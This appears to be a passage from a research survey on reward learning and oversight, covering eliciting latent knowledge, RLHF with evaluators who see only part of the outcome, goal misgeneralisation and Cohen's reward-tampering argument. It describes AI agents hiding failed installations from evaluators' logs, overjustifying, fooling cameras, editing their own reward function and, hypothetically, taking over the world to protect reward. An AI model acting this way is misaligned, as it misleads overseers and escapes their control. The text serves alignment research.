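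Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second output, called the reporter, to the network to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply reliable training answers only in cases they understand, and at least two very different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. The direct translator finds the parts of the network that represent the diamond's location and translates them into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted video.

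| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

If the training cases are all like the first two rows, the reporters give identical answers, so training does not favour either. If the labellers make any mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. A planner rewarded for the human simulator's answers would gain by faking the picture, just as it would if rewarded for good-looking video.

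Christiano and colleagues then try to favour the translator by penalising features that only the simulator should need, and look for a counterexample to each penalty:

- A penalty on complexity should count against the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that model is fixed, while the translation can become longer without an obvious limit as the predictor grows.
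- A penalty on waiting for the predicted video should also count against the simulator. But suppose a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal. A reporter can work out at that point that a person will see nothing wrong, and report that the diamond is safe.
- A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work. It fails if simulating the person's reasoning is cheap enough, but they leave open whether a well-chosen set of training cases could prevent this.

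Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another strategy, which uses pairs of worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the designer could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would not be enough by itself, because a reporter could base its answer on some other hidden fact, such as the colour of the thief's shoes.

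These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject one if they can describe a consistent situation where it fails. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly.

### Would maximising a learned concept produce diamonds?

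Researchers disagree about whether a learned concept of diamond would be good enough to maximise. Some doubt that diamond has a simple, natural description in an agent's model, and suspect that finding one is no easier than specifying the right objective directly. Others expect learned representations to supply such a description, because networks trained for other purposes already develop recognisable human concepts. For example, OpenAI found that a network trained to predict the text of reviews had a single unit that tracked whether a review was positive.

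A concept that works well for recognition can still fail under optimisation. Suppose a diamond detector gives plans that produce real diamonds a score of at most 0.9, but one random plan in 10,000 produces a fake that scores 1. A planner that compares 10 random plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding such a fake. If it compares 100,000, the chance is 99.995 per cent. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but the stronger planner almost always chooses a fake.

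Image classifiers have this weakness. A change too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog, and images optimised to look as much like a dog as possible to it can look monstrous to people. The optimists reply that researchers have partly solved this problem. With a more robust classifier, changing a picture of a cat until the classifier labels it a dog can produce an image that people also see as a dog. The optimists also suggest tracking the detector's uncertainty, so that the agent aims for clear cases of diamond instead of borderline ones.

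They concede that the result might be imperfect. A detector that recognised only typical diamond shapes would lead the agent to make many diamonds but never a planet of solid diamond. That would satisfy a designer who wants plenty of diamond but not one who wants the maximum. People still disagree about whether the detector's errors stay this harmless when a powerful planner searches for whatever the detector scores highest.

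### Planning with learned representations

Current robot planners provide small-scale evidence. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies LeWM, a system that encodes each image as 192 numbers and learns to predict how these numbers change when the agent acts. The designer supplies an image of the goal, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted encoding has the smallest straight-line distance to the goal image's encoding.

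In the simplest test, a dot has to move from one room to another through a doorway. The planner succeeded 91 per cent of the time when the goal was 25 steps away, but only 27 per cent at 75 steps. In the failed runs, the dot got stuck in places that were far from the goal but had encodings close to the goal's.

Methods that compare each encoding only with its nearest neighbours could reconstruct the layout of the rooms, so the encoding did contain the dot's position. You et al. therefore linked neighbouring encodings from the training data and measured distance along the links. This raised success at 75 steps to about 95 per cent without retraining. The new distance also did better than the old one when a perfect simulator replaced the learned predictions, so it was not just compensating for prediction errors. The old distance still did worse when the planner considered four times as many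 plans.

This result partly supports both sides of the diamond dispute, because the learned representation contained what the designer needed, but the obvious way of reading it sent the planner to the wrong place. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures how often standard planners produce plans that exploit a model's errors, and finds that the models cannot detect such plans. Limiting actions to their normal range removes only some of these plans. Good average predictions do not rule out the problem either. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) explains that planning requires the model to compare alternative actions correctly, including actions absent from the recorded data.

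A designer can also specify the goal in words, much like Hibbard's text specifications. In *Grounded World Model*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) start with a model that encodes videos and text in a common space, with each video close to text that describes it. They train a predictor to estimate the encoding of the video that would follow a sequence of actions. The planner then chooses the actions whose predicted encoding best matches that of the instruction.

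On 288 simulated tasks with new instructions and images, this planner succeeded 87 per cent of the time, while ten robot-control models trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22 per cent. With the true future videos instead of predicted ones, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time. That fell to 33 per cent with a smaller version of the video-language model, so the planner needs a good match between words and videos. It only had to choose among 12 demonstrated movements, which left little room to exploit errors. In a separate test, it had to search for precise pushes, and it moved the right cube at least 3 cm without disturbing other objects 51 per cent of the time. The pushing task was also harder in other ways, so the wider search may not explain the whole drop.

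These systems compute their objectives from internal representations, but in effect the objectives reward observations, not hidden states. LeWM encodes the current image, and Li and colleagues predict the encoding of a future video. Two plans that lead to the same video should therefore get the same score, even if one makes a diamond and the other a perfect fake. *GoalLadder* (2025) similarly rewards an agent for bringing the encoding of its current image closer to that of a goal image.

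### Rewards read from a language model's activations

Language models internally represent things that their text does not state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text, and estimates whether some concept is present.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses such a reading as a penalty. The researchers trained a model to find a target number and told it not to read a file that contained the number. The model could also earn full reward by learning that the target was always the lowest number in a given range. They found a direction in the model's activations that separated forbidden actions from permitted ones, and reduced the reward when the activations pointed that way. Models trained with this penalty read the forbidden file in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. They solved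 the task honestly 48 to 60 per cent of the time when the penalty used their own activations, and 71 per cent when it used those of a frozen copy of the original model.

This problem is easier than the SmartVault because the researchers knew which actions were forbidden and could label examples. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of checking whether a model's factual claims are true. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, searched the web and labelled claims by the smaller Gemma-3-12B-IT as supported or false. It also judged Gemma's attempts to correct or retract false claims. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce these judgements, then trained Gemma to make corrections and retractions that the probes scored highly.

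The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false claims. Ten percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer errors, and 13 from corrections and retractions. The other 35 came from inserting those corrections and retractions into the text as the model wrote it, which made its later claims more accurate. Without the insertions, the trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce errors by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 using Gemini.

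The probes also chose better corrections than Gemma did when asked to grade its own, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 attempts to choose from. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of its corrections that its grades did not reflect.

The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma, so the model being trained could not raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misled the probes. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this but say more training might change the result. They also argue that a small probe has less capacity to learn unintended rules than a full-sized reward model. Using a small probe resembles the complexity penalty in the SmartVault case and has a similar weakness. If Gemma already represents what a checker would believe, even a very small probe can read that instead of the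 truth.

These possibilities are hard to distinguish in this experiment because Gemini also graded the final results. Any false claim that Gemini consistently accepts would count as true in both training and evaluation, unless the researchers caught it in their manual checks.

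## What happens when people who see only part of the outcome supply the reward?

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a reward function for it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. People choose the better of two runs by an agent, over many pairs of runs. A program fits a reward function to their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to maximise that function. Developers have used RLHF and its variants to train language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

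When people see only part of the outcome, the reward learned from them depends on what they believe happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it appeared to be holding the ball. Giving the robot the ball's exact position would have made no difference, since the reward came from the evaluators' beliefs.

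### The return that evaluators teach

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns in such cases. They start from the usual model of an evaluator who sees everything. Let τ be a run, meaning the full sequence of hidden states, and let G(τ) be its return, the total reward that the evaluator would give it with full knowledge. The evaluator prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ with probability

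σ(β(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the better run. With β = 1, a run that is better by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time. The formula also gives the difference from the win rate, so a run that wins 73 per cent of the time must be better by 1. Enough comparisons therefore determine G up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best.

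Lang and colleagues then limit the evaluator to a view v(τ), the sequence of observations that run τ produces. The agent still sees the state. From the view, the evaluator forms a belief B(τ′ | v) about which run τ′ took place. These beliefs make up a matrix B with a row for each view and a column for each run. Multiplying B by the list of true returns gives the expected return for each view, and the evaluator bases choices on these values.

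The learning program still assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it attributes each judgement to the actual run. The return it learns is

G_obs(τ) = Σ B(τ′ | v(τ)) G(τ′), summed over all runs τ′

A run's apparent return is how good the run looks to the evaluator. It is an average over beliefs, like the linear belief-based rewards discussed earlier, but the beliefs are the evaluator's, and the evaluator may not know what the agent did. Two runs that look the same to the evaluator always have the same apparent return.

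Suppose an evaluator judges the cleaning robot by one image taken after it has acted, and the camera makes no errors. The evaluator knows that a picture might be covering the lens, and so assigns a probability of 0.8 to the room being clean when the image shows a clean room. The action Clean produces such an image 90 per cent of the time, so its average apparent return is 0.72, while Cover always produces one and has a return of 0.80. RLHF therefore teaches the robot to cover the lens, even though the evaluator has allowed for that possibility.

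A more suspicious evaluator who lowered the probability to 0.5 would still see a higher apparent return for Cover (0.50) than for Clean (0.45). The evaluator can only give one score to clean images and another to dirty ones. The robot's best action is to cover the lens if clean images score higher and to wait if dirty images do, so Clean is never the single best action. Lang and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that the failure doesn't depend on their model of how people choose.

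The robot's own belief state did not have this problem, because its filter took the robot's action into account. An evaluator who knew the robot's policy would be in a similar position. If the robot always covers the lens, this evaluator gives a clean image 0.5. If it always cleans, a clean image gets 1 and a dirty one 0, for an average of 0.9. Lang and colleagues prove in general that the average apparent return equals the true one if the evaluator knows the policy and the environment's probabilities and reasons perfectly. Such an evaluator could give correct feedback without watching, by calculating the policy's expected return. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and the policy also keeps changing during training.

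### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues describe the damage by comparing the apparent return of each run with its true return. If the apparent return is higher, the difference is the run's overestimation error. If it is lower, the difference is its underestimation error. Averaging over the runs that a policy produces gives the two errors for that policy. They then define two failures relative to a reference policy:

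- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its average apparent return are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its average true return are both lower than the reference policy's.

The second failure is less obvious because it gives the evaluator a more accurate picture. Their example is a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. Spending the full hour on last week's work leaves the adviser better informed but wastes 45 minutes that could have gone to planning.

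Their Theorem 4.5 compares two policies. The first is best by true return but not by apparent return, and the second is best by apparent return but not by true return. Relative to the first, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof relies on the fact that overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent return minus true return, both for every run and on average. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the apparent return and lowers the true one, so the difference between them grows. This means that overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both. A rise in overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

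The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same to the evaluator. If observations are random, the probability that the evaluator chooses one run over another is an average over the possible pairs of views. This average generally differs from the choice probability for the average returns, so inverting the formula no longer gives exactly G_obs. The theorem does not require the evaluator's beliefs to be reasonable. It also covers methods such as direct preference optimisation, which train a policy on people's choices without fitting a separate reward function.

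The proof is only accounting, so the theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. The two labels are also broader than their names suggest. Neither requires the agent to intend anything, and overjustification includes playing safe. Suppose options worth 10 and −100 look alike to the evaluator, as do options worth 6 and 4. The evaluator considers both members of each pair equally likely, so the option worth 10 appears to return −45 and the option worth 6 appears to return 5. If the option worth 4 occasionally turns into the one worth −100, the agent learns to choose the option worth 6. This choice counts as overjustification because its underestimation error is only 1, compared with 55 for the best option.

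Conversely, a policy can look better than it is and still be the best one available. Overestimating a policy does harm when it leads to that policy being chosen over a better one.

### How suspicious should the evaluator be?

In the room example, no level of suspicion could make cleaning the best choice, but suspicion matters in Lang and colleagues' main example because honest work and concealment leave different records. An assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator reads only a log, which shows a successful installation and also shows a failed one unless the assistant hides the error. If the log mentions the driver but not CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the driver or hid a failure.

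Installing the driver earns a reward of 1, and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed installation earns −5, and hiding the failure subtracts another r, here set to 1. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The apparent return for such a log is then 1 − 6p_H.

| Chance that the installation succeeds | What the assistant does | True return | Apparent return, p_H = 0.5 | Apparent return, p_H = 0.9 |
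|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 0.5 | Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 0.1 | Tries CUDA and logs any error | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | Tries CUDA and hides any error | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any error. With p_H = 0.5, hiding errors looks better because the evaluator partly believes that the assistant never tried, which makes this a case of deceptive inflation. With p_H = 0.9, the honest policy wins, as it does whenever p_H is above 5/(5 + r), which is 0.83 here. If the evaluator minds concealment more, the honest policy wins at a lower level of suspicion. With r = 5, for instance, the threshold falls to 0.5.

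If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the assistant should stop after the driver, but RLHF never teaches it to. With p_H = 0.5, it learns to attempt the installation and hide any failure, which is both deceptive inflation and overjustification under the definitions. With p_H = 0.9, it learns to attempt the installation openly, because although it will probably fail, the visible error at least shows that the assistant is not hiding one. Lang and colleagues show that no other level of suspicion would teach the assistant to stop, because a hidden attempt looks the same as stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds.

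Their second example reverses the roles of silence and success. The assistant has installed Python and can add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. The assistant can also choose a verbose log that records success, but the evaluator dislikes the verbosity. Suppose installing NumPy adds 5 to the return, a failed attempt subtracts 1, a verbose log of a success subtracts 1, and an attempt succeeds half the time. The evaluator's trust is the probability they assign to the assistant having installed NumPy when the log doesn't mention it.

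| What the assistant does about NumPy | True return added | Apparent return added, trust 0.9 | Apparent return added, trust 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs it with the default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs it with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does not try | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A trusting evaluator gives an assistant that did nothing most of the credit for installing NumPy, so the assistant learns to do nothing. A suspicious evaluator gives little credit for a quiet success, so the assistant learns to produce the unwanted log as proof. The learned policy switches at a trust of 0.3. The assistant doesn't learn the best policy, quiet installation, on either side of this threshold, because doing nothing looks the same as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible error.

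Lang and colleagues also ran RLHF on both examples with simulated evaluators, varying the evaluators' beliefs and the penalties. In the first example, the learned policy switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the second, it matched the prediction in all but four of the settings. The simulations confirm the calculations but do not show how real evaluators form beliefs.

### Misled evaluators in experiments

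Lang and Forré collect three experiments from 2024 in which trained systems exploited evaluators' mistaken beliefs. Cloud and colleagues gave an agent a simulated overseer that could not tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, the good outcome, or a ghost, the bad one. The agent learned to approach the ghost. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, a language model altered a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator wrongly concluded that the model had completed a checklist. Wen and colleagues had people with limited time or skill judge models' programs and answers to questions, and the models led them to overrate the work.

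The experiment with people is the most relevant to language models, although its evaluators lacked time and expertise more than access to the facts. The definitions of over- and underestimation still apply. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the evaluators always reach a firm verdict, the average overestimation error is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, and the average underestimation error is the share that are correct but rejected. All three experiments illustrate overestimation, but they do not show how often overjustification occurs in practice.

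### Correcting for what the evaluator saw

One remedy is to account for what the evaluators believed. If the designer knows they thought the robot hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that they value grasping, and the system can reward actual grasps from then on. In general, if the designer knows the belief matrix B, the learning program can look for a return function that explains the evaluators' choices given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues ask how much of the true return this recovers.

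With unlimited comparisons, the evaluator's choices determine only the expected return for each view, B·G, up to a constant. Adding a function G′ to G does not change these choices if B·G′ = 0, meaning that G′ averages to zero under every belief the evaluator might hold. Such functions form the kernel of B, ker B. Not all of them are possible, because the return of a run has to be a discounted sum of rewards for its states. The possible returns form im Γ, the image of the matrix Γ that turns state rewards into returns.

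Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 states that the choices determine G up to an added constant and any element of

ker B ∩ im Γ

This set is called the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine the best policy. Otherwise, more feedback of the same kind cannot narrow it.

In the CUDA example, the evaluator's choices are consistent with more than one reward function. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the reward for success with errors hidden and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without hiding changes none of the evaluator's choices. An assistant trained on this altered reward would hide errors, even though the designer has modelled the evaluator perfectly.

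In the NumPy example, the evaluator can't tell a quiet success from no attempt, but the scores still leave no ambiguity about the return. Other runs pass through the same states and leave logs that show exactly what happened, and their scores together determine the return for stopping after Python. The score for the log that both outcomes share then determines the return for a quiet success.

The researchers tested the correction on four versions of these examples, with simulated evaluators whose beliefs the program knew.

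| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a log that doesn't mention the package | Policy learned by standard RLHF | Policy learned with the evaluator's beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that it hides a failure | Try and hide errors | Try and hide errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that it hides a failure | Try and log errors | Stop after the driver (best) |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that it means success | Do not try | Install with the default log (best) |
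| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that it means success | Install with the verbose log | Install with the default log (best) |

Standard RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three of the four cases and failed in the first because of the ambiguity. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck, so the theory supports only its successes in the two NumPy cases.

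In all three successful cases, the evaluator underestimated the policy's return. The gap was largest for the assistant that stopped after the driver, whose return appeared 5.4 lower than it was. A designer who uses this method therefore has to rely on a model of the evaluators' beliefs and accept behaviour that looks worse to them than the alternatives.

That model will never be exact. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief matrix causes an error in the inferred return that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality grows as the matrix gets closer to leaving an ambiguity. If there is an ambiguity, correcting for beliefs may do harm. In one of their examples, some return functions fit the feedback but have optimal policies worse than the policy standard RLHF would choose.

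Other remedies change what the evaluator knows. The designer can give evaluators a complete view of some runs, which takes more resources, and combine those judgements with ones made from partial views. Evaluators could also question the agent about what they did not see, but this requires honest answers, and getting them is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Beliefs about features

Specifying B for a realistic task is close to impossible, because it needs a probability for every complete run given every view. People do not form such beliefs either. Lang and Forré replace the runs with features, which are the properties of a run that the evaluator cares about. Each run has some amount of each feature, and its return is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by the value the evaluator places on that feature. The evaluator has beliefs about the amounts instead of about complete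 runs.

In one of their examples, an evaluator judges computer code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block is valid but contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, so a return function that rewards them fits the feedback as well as the true one does.

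Adding one block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves this. Suppose the evaluator scores this block −3 and the block with the unnoticed vulnerability 2, and sees no other difference between them. A vulnerability must then be worth −5, so the block with the unnoticed vulnerability is really worth 2 − 5 = −3. The mistaken score does no harm because the designer knows what the evaluator believed when giving it.

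The designer must also know that the vulnerability exists. The method infers what people value from their feedback on cases they misunderstand, but it relies on something else to detect the features they miss.

No one has a list of the features that a person uses, so Lang and Forré ask how far the designer's model can differ from the true one. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and feedback that the other allows. This holds whenever a linear formula translates the first model's features into the second's, for both the actual amounts and the believed ones. They prove that the designer can infer the true return from a model that covers the evaluator's and is *complete*, meaning that the feedback leaves no ambiguity under that model.

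These two requirements are in tension because a more flexible model covers more possibilities but can also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré show this with a simplified version of the robot hand, which moves around a 2 × 2 grid and should press a button. The evaluator watches from below and cannot see the height of the hand or the button. Suppose the designer's model allows any reward for pressing in any position. It covers the evaluator's model, but it also allows a reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image. The evaluator cannot tell these positions apart, so the two rewards cancel in every judgement. If the designer instead assumes that turning or reflecting the scene does not change its value, the ambiguity disappears, and the model still covers the evaluator's.

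For real tasks, they suggest building the covering model from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. They hope a linear formula can translate the network's internal representations into the features people use. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing this to future experiments.

### When the learning system's model is wrong

In Lang and colleagues' analysis, the learning program has the actual sequence of states. In many applications, the program, like the people, has only observations and must compute its own beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies this case. Its program first learns a POMDP from recorded observations and actions. It then applies a filter to each pair of recorded runs and fits a linear belief-based reward to people's choices between them.

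The filter's model contains errors, so its beliefs are wrong to some extent, and the program attributes the choices to the wrong mixtures of states. Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper bound on the resulting error in the reward. It has three terms:

- a statistical term, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons;
- a term for errors in the filter's beliefs;
- a term for a correction that keeps the calculation stable.

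More comparisons directly shrink only the first term. With the chosen correction, the other two shrink roughly in proportion to the square root of the average belief error when that error is small. Halving them therefore requires beliefs with a quarter of the error, which takes a better model of the environment. Once the number of comparisons is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the belief error, collecting more improves the bound only slightly.

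A filter can also amplify its own mistakes, because each update starts from the previous belief. To rule this out, Zolnouri and Cayci require that

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how much the distributions of next states overlap for different current states, and κ_Φ does the same for the distributions of observations. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. When κ_P is high, past states soon have little effect on the current one, so old mistakes stop mattering. The cleaning robot's camera, with 5 per cent errors, gives κ_Φ = 0.1. A room left alone stays clean or dirty, so κ_P = 0. These values make the left-hand side 3.7, so the robot fails the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it can be too strict for nearly deterministic environments.

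The bound also becomes very loose for long runs, because its first two terms contain a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five steps and rewards of up to 1 per step, this factor can already be about 22,000. The result is therefore more useful for showing which errors extra feedback can reduce than for predicting their size.

Zolnouri and Cayci assume that people choose according to the beliefs of a filter that has a correct model and receives the agent's actions. Such an evaluator would score a covered lens differently from a clean room, so the errors in their analysis come only from the learning program. In the installation examples, by contrast, the program has the true states and the evaluator's beliefs are mistaken. A system that learns from people's partial views using its own imperfect model can have both kinds of error, and neither analysis bounds the combined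 error.

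## Does the input of the reward settle what a trained agent pursues?

A reward that corrects for everything the evaluators missed makes the right behaviour optimal, but it doesn't ensure that a trained agent will learn that behaviour. A planner that computes its actions from that reward will behave well as long as its model is accurate. Training, however, shapes a policy using only the numbers that the reward function returns. Two policies that take the same actions throughout training earn the same rewards on average, even if they would act differently later.

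### A room with no way to cover the lens

Suppose the cleaning robot trains only in rooms where Cover is unavailable. The camera reward and the state-based reward then rank all policies alike, and choosing Clean is best under both. At least three policies always choose it:

- one takes whichever action is most likely to leave the room clean;
- one takes whichever action is most likely to make the camera report "clean";
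- one chooses Clean out of habit, whatever the alternatives.

All three policies earn 0.90 on average under the state-based reward and 0.86 under the camera reward, so training with either reward does not favor one policy over another. If Cover later becomes available, the policy that aims at clean reports covers the lens, while the other two keep cleaning. A robot trained on the true state of the room could therefore cover its lens, and one trained on camera reports could keep cleaning.

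When two goals earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward has to determine which one the agent learns, such as the policy's initial weights or the features its network learns most easily. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect policies to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring reward more often. The robot receives the camera's report as input but has to infer the state of the room, so aiming for reports of a clean room may well be easier to learn.

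"Aim" here describes how a policy behaves, not what it feels or intends. Langosco and colleagues call the reward that a policy appears to maximise its behavioural objective, and they infer it from behaviour using Bayes' rule. If aiming for clean rooms and aiming for clean reports both predict that the robot will choose Clean, watching it clean a thousand rooms does not change the odds between the two aims. Watching it in one room where it could also choose Cover would be much more informative.

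### The message and what it refers to

A trained agent might also pursue the reward signal itself. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that has to infer its goal from its observations. They find that it can never distinguish the reward signal from what the signal refers to. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

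In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. To test which is right, it can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the first explanation and has a reason to control what the camera sees. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that is rewarded when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens.

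The box measures exactly what the designer wants, so choosing a better quantity to reward would not help. A state-based reward has the same problem if it reaches the agent through equipment the agent can interfere with.

In the interview, Cohen gives six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
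3. It does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control over its reward, if necessary by taking over the world.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four lead to tampering. The other two are needed to conclude that the agent would also take resources from people to protect its reward from even remote threats.

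The argument depends most on the assumption about plausibility. Cohen accepts that this assumption fails for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that records wins. The assumption is more credible for an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of cameras and computers.

The value of a test also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.8 per step, controlling the camera would yield 1, and a test forgoes one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability p and has n steps remaining after the test, testing is worthwhile when 0.2pn exceeds 0.8, so n must exceed 4/p. That threshold is 40 steps if p is 10 per cent and 4,000 if p is 0.1 per cent. This is why Cohen considers agents with short horizons much safer.

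The argument also assumes that the agent chooses its actions to maximise reward. AIXI does so by definition. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore restates the result as a claim about the optimal policy, and says only that an agent with enough intelligence and opportunity would plausibly follow it. Whether training produces such an agent is a separate question.

### Reward as reinforcement

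Critics of the argument think it usually won't. Many current systems are trained with policy-gradient methods, in which reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If the sight of a stain made the robot move its brush there, reward strengthens that response. It strengthens a desire for reward only if that desire helped to produce the action. The robot might later learn that covering the lens would bring more reward and still not be inclined to do it, just as people can know that a drug would be pleasant and not want to take it.

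The mathematics of training supports part of this. Suppose the robot is trained on the camera reward, chooses Cover with probability p and otherwise chooses Clean. The average update to its preference for Cover is proportional to

p(1 − p)(1.00 − 0.86)

This is 0.035 when p is a half, but 250,000 times smaller when p is one in a million. If training followed the average update exactly, a policy that started with p at one in a million would take over 9,000 times as long to reach a half as one that started at one in a hundred, even though covering the lens is optimal in both cases. The theorems that guarantee the agent eventually reaches an optimal policy generally require it to keep trying every action, which would destroy many real robots.

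The critics also argue that selecting policies for high reward need not produce reward-seekers, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every clean room in training brings reward, a policy that seeks clean rooms scores as well as one that seeks reward. An agent that already wants clean rooms may even have a reason not to tamper, since rewards for covering the lens would train it to stop cleaning.

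These points show that a trained agent need not pursue reward, but it still might. The clean-room example supports neither side, since training fits the pursuit of clean rooms and the pursuit of reward equally well. Language models also weaken one of the original arguments, that an agent early in training has no thoughts about reward that could be strengthened. A language model has already learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and a leading critic now accepts that training could strengthen such thoughts.

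There is little direct evidence of models seeking the reward signal itself. In an experiment by Denison and colleagues, a language model trained on tasks that were progressively easier to exploit edited its own reward function in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Models take shortcuts to pass tests far more often, but this shows only that they found an unintended solution. They might be pursuing the reward, a passed test or something else correlated with both.

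Cohen replies in the Hear This Idea interview that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games can do well only if it treats some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It could then tamper with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. He thinks such an agent needs a very strong bias towards the chess hypothesis, and that designers should ask where that bias would come from.

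Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the agent keeps learning its goal after training. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum post, points out that training and acting are separate in an agent that has finished training, but happen together in one that never stops learning. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target.

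| Kind of agent | What guides its actions in use | Argument that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that predicts its reward signal, such as AIXI | Predicted reward | Cohen and colleagues', if their assumptions hold |
| Planner with a fixed utility over modelled states | Predicted states | Neither; the main risk is a wrong model |
| Policy that has finished training and sees no more rewards | Whatever responses and aims training left | The critics' |
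| Policy that treats new feedback as evidence about its goal | Learned responses and its current hypotheses | Both; the result depends on which hypotheses it takes seriously |

### The coin at the end of the level

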